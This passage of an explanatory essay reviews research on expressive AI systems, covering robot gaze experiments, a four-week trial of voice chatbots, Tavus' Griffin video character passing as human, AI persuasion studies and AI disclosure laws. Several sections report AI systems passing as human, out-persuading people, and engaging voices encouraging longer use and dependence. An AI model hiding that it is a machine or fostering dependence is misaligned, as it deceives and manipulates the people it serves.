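A robot can also affect people just by meeting their eyes. In 2021, Marwen Belkaid and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 40 people as they played Chicken against iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. In the game, described in Neuroscience News' *When Humans Play in Competition With a Humanoid Robot*, two simulated cars drive towards each other, and each player chooses whether to give way or go straight on. Before each choice, the participant had to look at the robot, which either looked back or looked away.

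People took longer to decide when the robot looked at them, according to *When humans play with a humanoid robot, they delay their decisions*, an article from IIT, the team's research institute in Italy. The researchers' analysis suggests that people needed more evidence before deciding.

A robot's eye contact can also affect how honest people are with it. *Robot's Social Gaze Affects Conflict Resolution but not Conflict Adaptations* reviews an experiment in which people could answer the robot iCub honestly or deceptively, and deceived it less often on the turn after it had looked at them. In other work by some of the same researchers, people found the robot more engaging and human-like when it made eye contact.

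People in these experiments probably responded to the robot's gaze much as they would to a person's, although a program was varying it for the researchers' purposes. Slower decisions are not necessarily worse, and a little caution might even help in some jobs. But IIT warns that a robot with social signals could distract people in factories or air traffic control, where they need to focus. If a robot at the workbench looked up at Maria just as its arm began to slip, even a short delay before she pressed the stop button could matter.

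### Four weeks with a talking chatbot

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI have produced the best evidence on whether an expressive voice makes people lonelier or more attached to a machine over longer use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks.

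Participants were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, gives the instructions for the two voices. The engaging voice was to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", to express feelings openly and to reflect the user's emotions. The neutral voice was to be formal and efficient and to keep its tone level whatever the user felt. The instructions changed what the model said as well as how it sounded.

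The table shows how the voice groups differed from the text group at the end of the trial, adjusted for people's starting scores and daily use. A negative number means the voice group did better than the text group.

| | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 |

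All six differences are statistically significant but tiny. For the same amount of use, both voices did better than text, and participants who used the engaging voice were the least dependent. If the coefficients are in points on the scales, the effect on loneliness is about a twentieth of the standard deviation between participants (0.77).

The advantage faded among people who used the chatbot for longer each day, most clearly with the neutral voice. Compared with text, heavier use of the neutral voice was associated with less time spent with other people (−0.05) and more problematic use (0.03). Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not control how much people used it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

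Adjusting for daily use may also make the voices seem less harmful than they are. People spent 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice, which is about 42% more than with text. If an engaging voice does harm by keeping people talking, a comparison at equal use will leave that harm out. Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot. On average, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but without such a group, either change could be due to the season.

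The text version may have done worse because people revealed more about themselves when typing, perhaps for privacy. Its replies were also warmer, and warm words can apparently create attachment without a voice. An automated classifier found empathy in 47% of the text model's messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one.

People who thought the chatbot was affected by their emotions and shared them were slightly more dependent on it at the end of the study (0.04), as were people who trusted it more (0.13). It is again unclear which caused which, because depending on a chatbot may lead people to trust it or to believe it shares their feelings. Still, this belief may matter more than the sound of the machine's voice.

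### A video call with Griffin

Tavus announced that 48% of people took Griffin for a real person. According to Antipov's account of the test, an independent research platform recruited 54 people in the United States and Europe. Tavus told them they would have a one-minute video call with another participant about their plans for the year, but they talked to Griffin-Lite instead.

Afterwards, participants summarised what their partner had said and rated the conversation, including how far they trusted the partner and felt listened to. The question of whether they had thought the partner might be an AI came only at the end of the questionnaire. Twenty-six had taken it for a person and were, on average, 79% sure of their answer, while those who had recognised the AI were 81% sure. More than half of the participants had not considered during the call that the partner might be an AI. Those who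 became suspicious usually did so in the first 20 seconds.

In a similar test of Tavus' previous system, one person out of 41 was fooled. That system used separate models to generate the picture, perceive the user and time the conversation. Griffin handles these together, so it can nod while the user is talking and stop talking when the user interrupts. The difference between the previous system's 2% and Griffin's 48% is too large to be chance, though with 54 people, Griffin's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 61%.

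The test was easier to pass than the phrase "Turing test" suggests. In the usual version, judges know they might be talking to a machine and try to find out. Tavus had told participants they would meet a person, so Griffin only had to avoid raising suspicion for a minute. The result might be different after ten minutes, or if the user asked Griffin to do something unusual on camera.

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025), people who chatted by text for five minutes judged other humans to be human only 67% of the time. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 22% of the time. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports a harder test, in which judges compared a person and a machine side by side. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular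 character. Text models could therefore already pass as human, and Griffin comes close to doing so with a moving face and a live voice.

A test in which nobody expects a machine is a poor measure of intelligence, but its conditions are quite close to those of fraud, where the victim doesn't expect one either. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about 25 million dollars after a video meeting in which the other participants, including a senior manager, were fakes. The fraudsters had reportedly prepared the videos in advance, so the fakes could not hold a real conversation. A live model that answers questions would remove one of the few ways a victim could notice the deception. So far, Tavus has given Griffin-Lite only to a small group of testers, and it says it will add ways to tell people they are talking to an AI.

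### Does a voice or face persuade better than text?

Even if a face makes people more trusting, there is little evidence that it makes an AI system better at changing their minds, partly because text alone already works so well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people in Britain rated a policy on a scale of 0 to 100 and then discussed it by text with an AI system or a person. Ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points on average, and the AI system shifted them by 8.2 points more. A four-round tournament then selected the most persuasive amateurs, who shifted opinions by 7.2 points, still 5.6 points less than the AI system.

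Few trials keep the argument the same and change only the channel. Older studies compared interfaces with and without a human-like face. Nick Yee, Jeremy Bailenson and Kathryn Rickertsen combined 25 of these studies in 2007 and found that adding a face explained only about 2.5% of the variation in results. The face affected what people said about the interface more than what they did, and making it more realistic mattered less than having one. Those faces were crude by current standards, so a character like Griffin or Nuance Labs' Emma might have more influence.

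People may respond differently to smaller requests. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of whether talking on-screen characters can encourage environmentally friendly behaviour, cites earlier work which found that human-like cues can make people more likely to comply because they feel that someone is there. This fits the omelette experiment, in which participants found it hard to say no to a robot that had looked sad.

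A voice could also persuade indirectly, by holding people's attention. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people spent about two extra minutes a day with the engaging voice, even though it didn't argue for anything. A company could have used that time to try to sell them something.

### What expressive machines are good for

The same signals can warn people. One participant in the omelette experiment said that Robot C's voice had "let me know when he realized that he had dropped the egg". Robot B gave no such sign, and nearly all the participants were surprised when it changed how it handed over the next egg. Robot C could tell them that a change was coming, and the warning was accurate, since its program did switch to a different movement. The sad face was less informative, because a neutral "I dropped it" would have told people the same thing.

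Speech and gesture also help people who could not use a text-only assistant. UNESCO estimates that 739 million young people and adults lacked basic literacy skills in 2024. Others can read but cannot see a screen or type.

Engagement is a weaker defence, although companies like to use it. Runway, which turns single pictures into live characters, argues in *Building Interactive AI Characters Responsibly* that "Text chatbots work, but they don't engage us the way a face does." A face may help a bored student stay with a lesson. But in Fang and colleagues' trial, people also stayed longest with the engaging voice, and longer use was associated with worse outcomes. Whether engagement is good or bad depends on what it leads people to do.

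### Telling people that it is a machine

Lawmakers have mostly responded with disclosure rules. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design systems that talk directly with people so that those people are told clearly, by the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A wheeled robot with a screen for a face would probably need no announcement, but a character that half of its users take for a person certainly would. The EU separately bans inferring workers' emotions, so a character that did this at work would be illegal even if it announced that it was an AI.

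American rules vary by state, and several of the best known apply mainly to "companion" chatbots:

- California has required operators of companion chatbots to disclose the AI since 1 January 2026 if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Users known to be minors must also get a reminder at least every three hours.
- New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation, whatever the user's age.
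- An older California law forbids the use of a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.
- Utah requires businesses that use generative AI with consumers to admit it when a consumer clearly asks.

The two companion laws exclude many business tools, so they would not usually cover a workshop assistant, even one with a warm voice and a face.

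Disclosing that a voice belongs to a machine can greatly change how people behave if they would otherwise think it was human. In a field experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019, a Chinese financial company telephoned more than 6,200 customers to offer them a loan. A voice bot that did not identify itself sold as well as skilled staff, but when it said at the start that it was a machine, sales fell by almost 80%. The lost sales explain why some companies would rather not make this announcement. The experiment doesn't show that customers made better decisions when they were told, since some may have rejected a useful loan because they disliked machines.

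Labels do much less to weaken an argument. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI-written policy messages moved the opinions of 1,601 Americans by almost 10 percentage points. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but those told that an AI had written the message changed their minds about as much as those told that a human expert had. For *Your favorite creator isn't real*, an article from the investment firm a16z, the writer posted 20 videos of an invented influencer on TikTok. Eight ended up labeled as containing AI-generated media, with no visible effect on views or comments. This wasn't a controlled trial, but the result is consistent with the experiment.

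Telling people that they are dealing with a machine has a mixed effect on their feelings. In a 2024 study, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that messages from an AI made people feel more heard than messages from other people did, but that labelling a message as AI-generated weakened the feeling. Yet everyone in Fang and colleagues' trial knew they were using ChatGPT, and some still became dependent on it. The people who found it hard to disappoint Robot C could also see that it was a robot. Disclosure directly addresses the risk of mistaking a machine for a person, but users who know they are talking to a machine can still overrate its understanding or competence.

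Repeating AI notices probably adds little. Tech Policy Press' *A UX design perspective on improving AI safety* compares them with banner advertisements, which people learn to ignore, and says an hourly reminder is unlikely to cure emotional overreliance. It favours notices that tell people something relevant when they have to act. A study cited in *Whale You Go Green?* gives this idea some support. Participants rarely noticed manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less after a warning that came just in time. For Maria, "I have not checked this torque value" would be more useful than "I am an AI", which she already knows.

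### Plainer voices, or signals that mean something

The four-week trial offers little support for another remedy, making all machines less expressive by default. Overall, the neutral voice did no better than the engaging one, and heavy users fared worse with the neutral voice than with text on two of the four measures. The neutral voice also more often failed to offer support (13% of messages, compared with 8% for the engaging voice), which could hurt someone in distress. A flat voice can also mislead, because people may mistake formality for expertise.

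It would be more precise to remove only the signals that imply something false. An assistant can speak in a lively voice without claiming to know how Tom feels. A robot can report a dropped part without looking sad, and it doesn't need to ask whether it got the job.

Developers can also tie a signal to an event inside the system. A character could nod only after the system has matched Maria's words to one object on the bench and to an action it can carry out, rather than whenever she pauses. If the system finds two possible cables, the character would look from one to the other or ask which she means. This would make the character slower and less charming, since human listeners nod long before a sentence is complete. As a compromise, it could keep small movements that show only that the microphone is picking up her voice, and reserve a clear nod or an "OK" for instructions that the system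 has worked out. Many users might not learn the difference, though.

A buyer could test such a character without seeing its code by giving it ordinary instructions and an equal number that sound just as natural but are impossible to follow, such as a request for a tool that isn't on the bench. If the character nods at 90% of both kinds, Maria can't use its nods to judge whether it can follow an instruction. If it nods at 90% of the ordinary instructions and 10% of the impossible ones, she can rely on a nod for most purposes, though she should still check before anyone cuts the cable.
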